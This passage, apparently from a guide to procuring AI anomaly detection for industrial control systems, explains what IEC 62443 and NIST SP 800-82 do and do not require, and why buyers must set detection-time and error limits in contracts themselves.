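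On recordings from a batch process, however, only 5 of the 17 recommended updates improved detection. A long attack can also raise the result, so staff should find the cause before updating anything.

### IEC 62443 and NIST SP 800-82

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. NIST SP 800-82 is a US government guide to the same subject. Neither specifies an acceptable false-alarm rate, detection time or hidden error, so a system that meets both still needs the acceptance trial.

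IEC 62443-3-3, published in 2013, sets security requirements for whole control systems. A system must protect the integrity of its messages, validate the inputs that affect control, and be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. It must also support checks of its security functions during factory and site acceptance tests and scheduled maintenance. The requirements become stricter over four security levels, the highest of which is meant to protect against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills.

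A range test could satisfy the input-validation requirement and still miss the tank's drifting sensor. IEC 62443-2-1, revised in 2024, covers the plant owner's security programme, which is a natural place to assign responsibility for retesting.

SP 800-82 Revision 3, published in September 2023, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to industrial equipment, including controls for input validation, timestamps and fail-safe procedures. It also warns that security testing can disrupt a running plant, which is another reason to begin on separate equipment. The guide is voluntary for most private companies. A contract should name the edition of each document it relies on, and the buyer should check for newer editions first.

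AI standards don't yet set limits on detection time or hidden error. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that current international ones are mostly designed for office and business IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. A buyer who wants such a limit has to calculate it for the plant and write it into the contract.
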